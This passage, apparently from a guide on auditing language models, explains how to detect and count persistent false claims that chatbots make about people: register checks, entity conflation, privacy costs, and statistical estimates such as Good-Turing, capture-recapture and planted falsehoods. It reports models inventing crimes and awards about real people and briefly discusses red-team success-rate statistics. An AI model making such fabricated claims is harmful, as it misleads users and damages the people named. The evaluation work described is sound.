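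He could catch errors that no one could find by checking a knowledge base. For example, Grok 4 produced the false claim that he was interested in photography.

A model can avoid errors on this test by writing very little, so a score of zero doesn't mean that it knew much about him. GPT-5 nano made no errors but wrote the shortest answer. The longest answer, from gpt-oss-20b, was eight times as long and contained at least ten errors.

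Each model gave only one answer, so the results can't show which errors were persistent. But some errors appeared in several models. Grok 3, Grok 4 and gpt-oss-20b all credited him with a European Research Council award he never received, so a follow-up could start with that claim.

Monperrus also tested whether judge models could find these errors in the biographies when given a list of all the known falsehoods. Gemini 3 Pro did best, finding 87.5 per cent of the errors, and about 99 per cent of the matches it reported were correct. A judge that works from a list can't discover new falsehoods, but it could make testing for persistence much less work, because the person would mark only a few answers and the judge would then count how often each falsehood recurred in hundreds of others.

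One man's results are weak evidence about other people's. Most people haven't published research or software under their own names, as Monperrus has, though he describes himself as representative of average individuals. He also knows of nobody who shares his name, so his test avoids the confusion between namesakes that affects Keller.

The subject of a claim isn't always a reliable source either. People forget dates, and some would deny a true accusation. An auditor can take Keller's word about her hobbies, but should see a document before recording that a claim about her licence is false.

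Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, extended this approach to 303 residents of the European Union. Each participant chose three of 50 characteristics and entered the true answers. A tool called LMP2 then had GPT-4o complete sentences about the person, using at least 105 prompts for each characteristic. Participants judged 45 per cent of GPT-4o's top guesses correct. The share was 94 per cent for sex or gender and 4 per cent for date of birth.

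Many of the correct answers were probably inferences from the name. Among participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, 50 per cent of the guesses were right, compared with 28 per cent among those who didn't. The wrong guesses also need careful interpretation, because the tool instructed the model to output only the missing words and gave it no option to decline.

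### What official registers can settle

Registers of companies, court cases and licensed professionals include many people who have no Wikipedia article, but the large audits described so far relied mainly on other sources. The claims a register can settle depend on what the law requires it to contain, which varies between countries.

A professional register is the best evidence about Keller. If the register must list every notary and every suspension, an unbroken entry since 2004 contradicts the claim that she lost her licence in 2015. Unlike in Wikidata, a missing record in such a register counts as evidence.

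Company registers typically give directors, a registration date and an address, but may not show who founded a company. A register entry listing Marta Oduya as the first director of Corvane Instruments would support her claim to have founded it, but the founding deed would settle the question.

Court records can confirm that a case took place, but a missing record is weaker evidence that no case took place. The case may have been in another district or country, or a court may have sealed the file. Specific accusations are easier to refute than vague ones. ChatGPT's false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen included two murders and a 21-year sentence, which would have left records in Norway. If the claim were only that someone "has had trouble with the law", the auditor would not know which court's records to check.

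Registers also contain people who share a name, so the auditor needs a licence number, date of birth or address to confirm that an entry is for the right person. If that person is a private individual, they may be the only one who can supply this information.

### Contradictions between a model's own answers

Sometimes a model's answers show that one of its claims is false even when no outside source is available. If it says that Keller was born in 1995 and became a notary in 2004, at least one date is wrong, since nobody becomes a notary at nine. Both dates could be wrong, and the contradiction doesn't reveal the right ones.

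Random errors often contradict each other, so the auditor should first check that each answer is stable. If the model nearly always gives 1995 when asked about a woman's birth and 2004 when asked about her career, at least one of the two is a persistent error. The contradictory claims about marriages that Ghosh and colleagues found in GPT-4.1's answers are similar leads, but an auditor would still need to check that both answers recur.

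One possible cause is conflicting training text. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers train a model on two biographies of the same person that differ in a single detail, such as the person's university, and then prompt the model for that detail.

This method misses false stories that are internally consistent. If a model learned from one mistaken article that Daniel Whitcombe founded Corvane, its answers about his role, the date and the first product might all agree with one another.

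### Which facts a model ties to a name

Another approach is to measure how likely a model finds different statements about a person. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, did this with a dataset called WikiMem, which he built from Wikidata. The test has four steps:

1. Take a true fact about a person, such as an occupation, and write it in 11 different ways.
2. Make 100 false versions of each sentence by replacing the true value with other values of the same kind.
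3. Calculate how surprising the model finds each version. The measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower for more likely text.
4. Correct for what the model would expect of similar names, and rank the values. If the true one comes first, the model has passed for that wording.

The correction uses scrambled versions of the name, such as "Jane Eod" for "Jane Doe". For each value *v*,

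score(*v*) = average NLL with the scrambled names − NLL with the real name.

Staufer's full formula also includes a generic subject, "This person", but at the setting he used, that part cancels out.

Some invented figures for Anna Keller the notary show why the correction matters.

| Occupation | NLL, scrambled names | NLL, "Anna Keller" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 4.9 | 5.0 | −0.1 |
| Notary | 7.4 | 7.0 | 0.4 |
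| Dentist | 7.4 | 5.1 | 2.3 |

"Nurse" has the lowest NLL for Keller, but it is just as likely for the scrambled names, so the model does not link it to her in particular. "Dentist" is about ten times as likely with her name as with the scrambled ones (e^2.3 ≈ 10), which suggests a real association, presumably with the other Anna Keller.

Staufer tested 15 models on 200 people, half of them well known and half less so, using five facts such as occupation and birthplace. For Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 38.8 per cent for well-known people and 22.4 per cent for the others. Picking at random from one true and 100 false values would succeed about 1 per cent of the time. The paper is unclear about what these rates measure, because Staufer describes them as the share of wordings that succeed but also says that a fact fails if any one wording does.

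Staufer looked for true facts that models had memorised. The same ranking could also flag a false value that a model ranks first, although his study didn't test this. If "dentist" came first in ten of the 11 wordings and Keller confirmed that she is a notary, the auditor would have a good candidate for a persistent false claim.

However, the alternatives would have to include the false value, and a hundred names drawn at random would almost certainly not include Daniel Whitcombe. The auditor should therefore ask the model ordinary questions first and add its answers to the list. The auditor also needs to ask ordinary questions afterwards, because the corrected score doesn't show what users will read. In the example, the model might tell them that Keller is a nurse.

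Many commercial chat services also don't report the likelihood of text that the auditor supplies, so Staufer and Morehouse used sentence completion instead. As a different control, they tested eight models on 100 invented names. Models often gave confident default answers, such as "+1" for a phone number. If a model makes the same false claim about Keller and about invented people, the claim is probably a default answer and not something the model learned about her, but it is still an error about her.

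The lesser-known people in Staufer's study all had Wikidata entries. For anyone without one, the true values have to come from the person or a register.

### When every sentence is true of somebody

Suppose a model answers a question about Anna Keller with this short biography, and a program checks each sentence separately.

| Sentence | The notary | The dentist |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Keller is a notary. | True | False |
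| She was born in 1975. | True | False |
| She opened her office in 2004. | True | False |
| She lost her licence in 2015. | False | True |
| She appealed the following year. | False | True |

Each sentence in the biography is true of one of the women, so a program that accepts evidence about either will score it at 100 per cent. But the biography describes a notary who lost her licence, and no such person exists. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) calls this kind of mistake entity conflation.

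*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives a real example in which a Llama 2 model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer, and the death year is that of an American football figure with the same name. Because Wikipedia supports each statement in the biography, it received a perfect score on FActScore, a standard measure.

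To fix this, Chiang and Lee group the statements that a reader would take to be about one person, find the real person who best fits the group, and check every statement in it against that person's page alone. Keller's biography would then count as a description of the notary, and its score would fall to three out of five.

To test the method, they gave models Wikipedia passages retrieved for names that several people share, and asked for biographies. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. Grouping the statements lowered the score from 94.8 to 78.4 per cent for Llama 2 13B, and from 98.3 to 92.1 per cent for a 2023 version of ChatGPT, which usually described the namesakes separately. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) also found that models often merged people with the same name when given documents about several of them. Neither study covers newer models, which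 may do better.

The remedy depends on a separate page for each person. Chiang and Lee discuss a doctoral student who isn't in Wikipedia but whose name appears on a LinkedIn profile and several lists of publications. Somebody has to work out which of these refer to the same person before checking any claims. For Keller, even a correct grouping shows only that the notary's records don't support the last two sentences, whereas the register of notaries shows that she never lost her licence.

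Naming Keller's profession in the question may keep the dentist's history out of the answer. But Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* that extra details can introduce bias or steer a model towards stereotypes. It is therefore worth asking the question both ways and comparing the answers.

### The privacy cost of looking

Searching for false accusations against private people involves collecting those accusations. An auditor who asks a model about the criminal records of 10,000 people will end up with a file that links names to crimes. Many entries may be false and some true, and a leak could do harm either way. Checking the entries also means gathering real personal details, and *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) examines the privacy risks of using language models to combine people's public traces. If the audited model is commercial, every question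 also sends a name to its provider.

The auditor may also have legal duties. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, argue that researchers who decide which personal data to process, and how, can be "data controllers" under the GDPR, the law behind the complaint about Holmen. Such researchers would need a lawful basis for the processing, such as consent. Article 10 also restricts the processing of data about criminal convictions.

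Researchers often avoid these problems by testing only claims about famous people. Nolte and colleagues used the US president in their example to avoid exposing someone less known. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), a study of how models judge people from incomplete texts, used public figures and collected no personal data from private individuals. These precautions are sensible, but if every study takes them, none will check claims about people whom reference works omit.

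One solution is to test models on people who consent. These people supply the true answers and can use the results to demand corrections. A data protection lawyer whom Staufer and Morehouse consulted recommended recording the time, the model version, the prompts, the number of calls and how reliably the claim appears. Staufer and Morehouse also propose that regulators treat what a model consistently outputs about someone as personal data, whether or not it is true, but not give people a right to correct inconsistent guesses. This distinction is close to the one between persistent false claims and random errors.

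The weakness of relying on consent is that volunteers decide what gets tested. In a separate survey by Staufer and Morehouse, phone numbers and medical conditions were among the details that worried people most. Yet of the 303 people who used the tool, only four checked their phone number, nine a medical condition and three their convictions. The participants were also mostly young and male. People who don't know that a chatbot can invent a criminal record are unlikely to volunteer for an audit.

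A better design would assign the questions at random. If each of the 303 participants had been assigned three of the 50 characteristics, about 18 would have tested convictions, though some might have dropped out. The auditor could also invite people drawn at random from the population and show the answers about each person only to that person. If participants reported only whether the model had repeated a false accusation, the auditor could count such claims without keeping a list of them. The provider would still receive the names, and anyone who declined the invitation would remain untested.

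## How to estimate what a search has missed

An auditor who finds 125 persistent false claims in a language model can't tell from that number whether the model makes 130 of them or 13,000. The auditor also needs an estimate of *coverage*, the share of discoverable claims that the search has found, under a stated weighting. Ecologists and software testers have methods for the same problem with unseen species and undiscovered bugs. A few researchers have used these methods for other questions about language models, but applying them to persistent false claims is still only a proposal.

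### Coverage depends on the weights

Suppose a model makes one persistent false claim about each of 1,000 entities, and an auditor finds 125 of them. The auditor gives an ordinary mistake a harm score of 1 and a false accusation of crime a score of 100.

| Claims | In the model | Found | Monthly questions about each entity | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes about well-known entities | 100 | 80 | 900 | 1 |
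| Ordinary mistakes about obscure entities | 850 | 44 | 10 | 1 |
| Accusations of crime against obscure people | 50 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

If every entity counts equally, the audit's coverage is 12.5 per cent. Users ask 99,000 questions a month about these entities, 72,450 of them about entities whose false claims the audit found, so coverage weighted by questions is 73 per cent. Coverage weighted by harm is only 4 per cent, because the audit missed 49 of the 50 accusations. An auditor who thinks harm also depends on the number of readers could multiply the two weights, which gives 49 per cent.

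A developer might look at the 73 per cent, while a regulator who wants to protect private individuals would care more about the 4 per cent. Harm scores are also a matter of opinion, so the auditor should publish the counts for each group and let readers apply their own scores.

In a real audit, nobody knows how many claims the model makes in each group. The auditor has to estimate those numbers.

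### The list an auditor draws from

A *sampling frame* is the list from which an auditor draws the entities to test, and any estimate from the test applies only to entities on that list. A random sample of Wikidata entries, however large, cannot be used to estimate false claims about people who have no entry.

A list taken from Wikipedia leaves out many lesser-known people and organisations. Wikipedia's editors generally accept an article only if independent published sources have covered its subject, and few local firms or private individuals have had such coverage. Users still ask about these subjects, and about half of the entities that Zhao and colleagues took from real chatbot conversations had no Wikipedia page.

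A list made from conversations has gaps too. Zhao and colleagues used only English messages and excluded toxic ones, which may have removed some questions about crimes and scandals. They also dropped entities with no usable web page, so the list might have left out someone as little known as Arve Hjalmar Holmen. Complete logs of users' questions would be better, but AI companies hold them and outside auditors normally can't see them.

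An auditor can add names from registers of companies and licensed professionals, but a name that appears on two lists is then about twice as likely to be selected. The auditor can correct for this by giving that name half the weight in the results.

### How common false claims are

The simplest estimate comes from testing entities drawn at random. Suppose an auditor tests 300 companies drawn at random from a list of 100,000 and finds no persistent false claims. If the model made such claims about a share *p* of the companies on the list, the chance of finding none would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 0.01. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the share is below about 1 per cent, which still allows for false claims about nearly 1,000 companies.

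If *n* tests find nothing, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 entities. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make an AI model misbehave. It shows how quickly a clean result becomes weaker evidence as the behaviour gets rarer. Suppose a model gives 520 harmless answers in a row, and its true rate of harmful answers is either 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent. The clean result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. If the two possible rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, which is very weak evidence.

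A plain random sample from a long list consists almost entirely of obscure entities. The auditor can learn about well-known ones too by dividing the list into bands by popularity and sampling each band. Suppose a list of a million entities contains 1,000 that attract 60 per cent of users' questions, 20,000 that attract 30 per cent, and 979,000 that attract the remaining 10 per cent. The auditor tests 300 from each band and finds persistent false claims about 4, 5 and 8 per cent of them. Weighting the bands by their number of entities gives a rate of 7.9 per cent, while weighting them by questions gives 4.7 per cent. Nearly all the uncertainty in the 7.9 per cent comes from the obscure band, so an auditor who mainly wanted that number should have drawn most of the sample of 900 from that band.

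### Checking several facts about each entity

Much of the work of checking a claim about an obscure person is identifying the person and finding the right documents. Checking more facts about the same person then takes little extra work. Researchers who measure the accuracy of knowledge graphs, which are large collections of triples, use this to save money.

In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) applied the idea to 11,184 links between terms in research abstracts and entries in standard vocabularies, mostly biomedical ones. They divided the links into five subject areas and grouped those with identical wording. Within each area, they selected groups at random, with each group's chance of selection proportional to its size, and experts checked up to five links from each selected group. After 2,749 checks, they estimated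 that 91.5 per cent of the links were correct, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points.

Martinelli and colleagues calculate that this took about 29 per cent less time than checking the same number of scattered links. But that compares equal numbers of links, not equal precision. By the usual formula, a simple random sample of about 135 links would give the same margin of error. Part of the reason may be that links with identical wording tend to be right or wrong together, so checking five reveals little more than checking one.

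Whether the method pays for an audit of people therefore depends on how strongly errors about the same person go together. Suppose identifying someone takes ten minutes and checking each fact takes two. Checking one fact about each of 1,000 people takes 200 hours. If the correlation between errors about the same person is ρ, five facts about one person are worth

5 / (1 + 4ρ)

facts about different people. At ρ = 0.2, five facts are worth about 2.8. The auditor then needs five facts about each of 360 people to get the same precision, which takes 120 hours. If errors about a person always came together (ρ = 1), five facts would be worth only one, and the job would take 333 hours. A small trial would show which case is closer.

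*KGEval* (Ojha and Talukdar, 2016) saves effort in another way, by using logical links between facts. If a person confirms that the Joe Louis Arena is the home stadium of the Red Wings, a program can infer that the arena is a stadium and that the Red Wings are a sports team. In the paper's example, three checks settle all eight facts and give the correct accuracy of 75 per cent, whereas three random checks gave 66.7 per cent on average over five trials. This comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because random checks are unbiased and would average 75 per cent over many trials. A more serious problem for an audit is that the facts with the most logical links are probably those about well-documented entities.

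### The chance of meeting a new false claim

Suppose an auditor draws 2,000 questions at random from those that users ask, puts them to a model, and retests each false answer to see whether it persists. The auditor finds 140 answers that contain a persistent false claim, with 90 distinct claims among them. Of these claims, 75 appear once, 10 appear twice, and the other 5 account for the remaining 45 answers.

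The 75 claims that appear once show how much is missing. Pick any of the 2,000 questions and imagine that the auditor had asked it last. It would have revealed a new claim only if the claim in its answer appeared in none of the other 1,999 answers. That is true of 75 questions. Because the order was random, the chance that another question meets a new claim is about

75 / 2,000 = 3.75 per cent.

The *missing mass* is the probability that the next draw shows something not seen in any earlier draw. The Good-Turing rule, which Kalai and Vempala used in their proof about rare facts, estimates it. On average the estimate is very slightly too high, because it strictly applies to a search one draw shorter than the real one.

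The auditor divides the number of false claims that appeared exactly once by all 2,000 questions, although most of the questions produced no false claim. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes this version of the rule, which counts only the items of interest that appear once. Its method keeps a separate estimate for each source of items, to help decide which source to ask next. An auditor with three programs that write questions could use these estimates to choose the program most likely to turn up something new.

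In the example, the model answered 7 per cent of questions with a persistent false claim. The missing mass accounts for 3.75 of those 7 percentage points, so the auditor's coverage, weighted by questions, is only about 46 per cent.

The estimate has a margin of error. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) gives a general limit on the error that shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many questions. For a particular sample, if *f*₁ claims appear once and *f*₂ appear twice in *n* questions, a standard approximation for the 95 per cent margin is

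1.96 × √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂ − *f*₁²/*n*) / *n*.

Here that comes to 0.9 percentage points, so the missing mass is probably between 2.8 and 4.7 per cent.

The number of undiscovered claims is harder to estimate than the chance of meeting one. A common method, the Chao1 estimator, gives about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), or 75²/20 ≈ 281. The model would then make about 371 persistent false claims in total, and the auditor would have found 24 per cent of them. This total is best read as a minimum, because the counts would look almost the same if the model also made 100,000 false claims that each came up in one question out of a billion.

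### What software testers have learned

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these estimates from ecology to fuzzing, which looks for faults in software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. He ran a well-known fuzzer on an image-processing library and counted the different paths that inputs took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 447 in 63.6 million, or 7 in a million. Twelve hours later, it had fallen below 1 in a million.

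The fuzzer had found no crashes, and a crash on an untried path would count as a new path. The estimated chance of finding a new path was therefore also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash. An auditor who has found no false claims could use the same reasoning if there is something more common to count.

Böhme also shows why a tester shouldn't stop just because nothing new has turned up for a while. Estimates based on the time since the last discovery changed by up to four orders of magnitude within seconds, while the Good-Turing estimate stayed fairly steady.

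These numbers describe the fuzzer's inputs, not what people do with the software. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same fraction to reports from users who test a program before its release, to estimate the chance that a user meets a defect nobody has reported. Likewise, if the 2,000 chatbot questions in the example had come from an auditor's program, 3.75 per cent would be the chance that the program's next question finds something new. The chance for a user might be very different.

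The fraction is an upper bound only on average. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas simulated a program with 20 equally common defects. After 25 user encounters, the fraction averaged 29.3 per cent and the true chance of meeting an unseen defect averaged 27.7 per cent. But in 47 per cent of the simulations, the fraction was below the true chance. An auditor who wants a cautious figure should use the top of the margin, which is 4.7 per cent in the example, instead of 3.75 per cent.

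The method also needs a record of every encounter with a defect. A list with one entry per defect makes each one look as if it appeared only once. Lists of lawsuits over chatbots' answers have this problem, because a court file records a dispute but not how many users saw the claim.

### How finely to group the claims

All these estimates depend on when two answers count as the same claim. The nine outputs about sexual misconduct in Robby Starbuck's complaint could count as one claim that appeared nine times or as nine claims that appeared once each. If the auditor's 2,000 questions had also produced these outputs, the estimated missing mass would be 3.75 per cent if they counted as one claim and 4.2 per cent if they counted as nine.

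In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, a study of prompts rather than false claims, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) show how large the effect can be. They wanted to know how many different instructions could improve a language model's prompt for a given task, so they had a model suggest 180 for each of five tasks. A program then grouped suggestions that shared enough words.

Nearly every suggestion was unique under a strict grouping rule, and the chance of a new one stayed close to 100 per cent, so the supply seemed endless. A looser rule gave estimated totals of about 191 to 550 for the same suggestions, depending on the task.

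Other choices affected the estimate just as much. For one set of suggestions, the estimated total was 337 when a small Qwen model produced them and 1,061 when a stronger model did. Leaving out one of the repeated runs changed the estimate of 337 to between 159 and 498, depending on the run. A single estimate of the number of false claims in a model would deserve the same suspicion.

People also find grouping difficult. Böhme cites a study in which expert taxonomists correctly judged whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee only 60 per cent of the time. An auditor should fix the grouping rule before the search begins, and also report the results under a stricter and a looser rule.

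### Estimates of unseen knowledge and rare answers

The closest application to language models concerns true statements. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, estimated how many mathematical theorems and human diseases models could name if somebody kept asking. For theorems, they asked each model 30,000 times for a list of 20. Their program, KnowSum, checked the answers against reference works, discarded the false ones, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem appeared. It then used a smoothed form of the Good-Turing rule to predict how many more theorems would appear in a hundred times as many answers.

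Including estimates of unseen theorems changed the ranking of the models. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but their estimated totals were 1,064 and 1,189. Li, Xin and colleagues conclude that models typically express 20 to 50 per cent of what they know, but their results for theorems range from 19 to 84 per cent, with seven of the nine models above 50 per cent. Extrapolating so far beyond the sample is also risky, and Böhme notes that ecologists would normally go no further than twice the sample size.

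An auditor could reverse the filter to keep only the false answers, and use them to estimate how many false claims a model could produce in response to one kind of request. The auditor would still have to test each claim for persistence, because a claim that appears once in 600,000 answers is almost certainly a random error.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the different question of how likely a known kind of bad answer is to appear when millions of people use a model. For each prompt in a small test, they measure the probability that the model gives the bad answer, even if it never does so in practice. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases.

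The method assumes that −ln *p* for the worst prompt falls by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 questions that users might ask about the notary Anna Keller, and measures how often the answers contain the claim that she lost her licence. The worst question in 100 produces the claim 0.1 per cent of the time, and the worst in 1,000 does so 1 per cent of the time.

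| Number of questions | −ln *p* for the worst question | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.0 | 13% |

Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in a test. Most of their experiments concerned instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

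The method can also forecast the share of prompts whose probability of producing a given false claim exceeds a chosen threshold. With a high threshold, that is close to the share of questions on which the claim persists across samples. But the auditor must already suspect the claim, so the method can't find unknown ones. The forecasts also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as users' prompts, so the sampling frame problem remains.

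### When two teams search separately

If two teams search the same model independently, the overlap between their lists gives another estimate of the total. Ecologists call this *capture-recapture*, because they catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. Suppose team A finds 60 persistent false claims, team B finds 50, and 12 are on both lists. Team A has therefore found 12 of team B's 50 claims, or 24 per cent. If that is also its share of all the claims, the total is

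60 / 0.24 = 60 × 50 / 12 = 250.

Together the teams have found 98 different claims out of an estimated 250, so about 152 remain to be found. The teams found only 12 claims in common, so the estimate of 250 has a standard error of about 50 from chance alone.

The estimate is too low if both teams concentrate on the same kinds of entity. Suppose the model makes 500 persistent false claims, 100 about well-known entities and 400 about obscure ones. Team A finds 40 per cent of the claims about well-known entities, team B finds 30 per cent, and each finds 5 per cent of the claims about obscure ones. Team A then has 60 claims and team B has 50, as before. They would have about 13 in common, 12 of them about well-known entities. The formula gives about 230, less than half the true number.

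False claims that neither team could have found don't affect the estimate. If both teams worked from Wikipedia, the model could make ten thousand false claims about people Wikipedia doesn't mention, and the estimate would still be 250. Böhme makes a similar point about Madagascar, which has many species that a survey of rainforests elsewhere would miss.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If one team studies companies and the other studies people, their findings will barely overlap, even if there are few claims to find. The overlap will also look too small if the teams describe the same claim differently and nobody notices the match. Missing three of the 12 matches would raise the estimated total from 250 to 333.

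Two teams using different methods are better than two runs of the same program. One team could start from a company register and the other from users' questions, and they could agree in advance on which entities and facts the search covers.

### Searches that follow errors

The Good-Turing rule assumes that every question comes from the same distribution. Stochastic error ascent and similar programs break this assumption because they choose each question based on earlier errors. Suppose such a program finds several false claims about instrument makers and keeps asking about them. It soon finds each of those claims at least twice. Few claims then appear only once, so the estimated missing mass falls towards zero, even if the program has never asked about people in other occupations, such as dentists.

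Böhme's fuzzer also adapts to what it finds, and his results suggest that this affects the estimates. He used the Chao1 estimator to calculate how many paths the fuzzer could discover in total. His counts imply an estimate of about 6,400 after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24, when the display showed 98 per cent of paths found. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392, so the true figure after 24 hours was at most about 95 per cent. Böhme still found the estimates reasonably accurate across six programs, and they improved with time as the fuzzer's behaviour stabilised. The behaviour of a program that keeps directing its search towards errors might never stabilise.

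*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points to the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, a method used in ecology that can correct for a search being more likely to test some entities than others. It weights each false claim found by the inverse of its chance of selection. If a program had a 50 per cent chance of testing each instrument maker and a 1 per cent chance of testing each dentist, a false claim about an instrument maker would count as two claims and one about a dentist as 100. The program has to record these chances, and every entity must have some chance of selection. For an elaborate adaptive search, the chances may be too complicated to calculate.

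A separate random sample is simpler. After the adaptive program has run, the auditor tests entities drawn at random from the whole list, without using the program's results. Suppose this sample reveals 40 persistent false claims, six of which the program had already found. The program's coverage, counting entities equally, is then about 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 6 to 30 per cent. If the program found 600 claims in all, the model probably makes about 4,000.

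This is capture-recapture without its main weakness. The program can search anywhere, because only one of the two lists has to be random for the estimate to work. If the auditor samples users' questions instead of entities, the same calculation gives coverage weighted by questions.

### Planting false claims on purpose

An auditor can also measure *recall*, the share of known false claims that a search finds, by planting them in a model. The auditor trains a copy of an open model on 100 false statements, checks that it repeats them, and gives it to someone who runs the search without knowing what the statements are. If the search finds 35, its estimated recall is 35 per cent, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

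Researchers have already used the parts of this method. Slocum and colleagues trained false facts into models, though for a different purpose. Spangher and colleagues planted known rules, such as whether a text contains a question mark, to check that their measuring method could recover them. Nobody seems to have published such a test of a search for persistent false claims.

The planted claims need to resemble natural ones. A falsehood that researchers have trained heavily into a model may appear under every wording, while a natural one may appear under only some. The set should therefore include weak and strong claims about both famous and obscure entities. It should preferably use invented people, to avoid spreading new accusations against real ones.

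The number of planted claims matters too. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well language models find security flaws in files that contain a known number of them. It reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters found 70 per cent of the flaws in C files with one flaw each, but only 15 per cent in files with nine. The models tended to stop after reporting a few. If a judge model behaves the same way when it reads a long biography, its recall on biographies with one error would be a poor estimate of its recall on those with nine.

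The auditor should also run the search on the same model without the planted claims, to measure how often it raises false alarms. Kaur's analysis shows why this rate matters. Suppose a search raises an alarm 90 per cent of the time for a bad model and 10 per cent of the time for a good one. A single run without an alarm is then nine times as likely with the good model. If the search raised an alarm 90 per cent of the time for both, a run without one would not help the auditor tell them apart, even though the search detects most bad models.

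An auditor can add known falsehoods to a commercial model's answers before a judge model reads them, even though nobody outside the company can plant claims in the model itself. This measures how many false claims the judge misses, but not how many the questions fail to elicit.

### Comparing one search with another

Published success rates are often hard to compare because they measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study of two ways to get harmful answers from a Llama 2 model. One method succeeded on 89 per cent of requests and the other on 31 per cent. The 89 per cent figure came from generating 392 answers to each request and choosing the most promising, while the 31 per cent figure came from a single answer to each. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least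 once in 392 attempts.

Audits of false claims can go wrong in the same way. Suppose one auditor counts an entity if any of 20 answers contains a given false claim, and another counts it only if at least 16 of the 20 do. If the model makes the claim in 5 per cent of its answers, the first auditor has a 64 per cent chance of counting the entity and the second has almost none.

Comparing two models' accuracy also requires drawing their questions from the same distribution. An adaptive program chooses questions based on each model's earlier errors, so the two models face different questions and their error rates don't show which is more accurate. Both models should instead answer the same random set of questions.

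Using the same judge for both models isn't enough either. If the true share of false claims is α, the share that a judge reports is on average

(share of false claims it catches) × α + (share of true claims it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both misbehave half the time and the judge classifies about 80 per cent of each system's answers correctly. The judge still gives misbehaviour rates of 46 per cent for one system and 60 per cent for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

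The distortion is worse when false claims are rare. Suppose 2 per cent of the claims that each of two models makes are false, and a judge catches 80 per cent of these. It wrongly flags 1 per cent of the first model's true claims and 5 per cent of the second's, perhaps because the second writes in a less direct style. The judge then reports 2.6 per cent for the first model and 6.5 per cent for the second. To correct this, the auditor has people check a random sample of the judge's verdicts on each model, and calculates

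α = (reported share − share wrongly flagged) / (share caught − share wrongly flagged).

For the second model, that is (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, the same as for the first.
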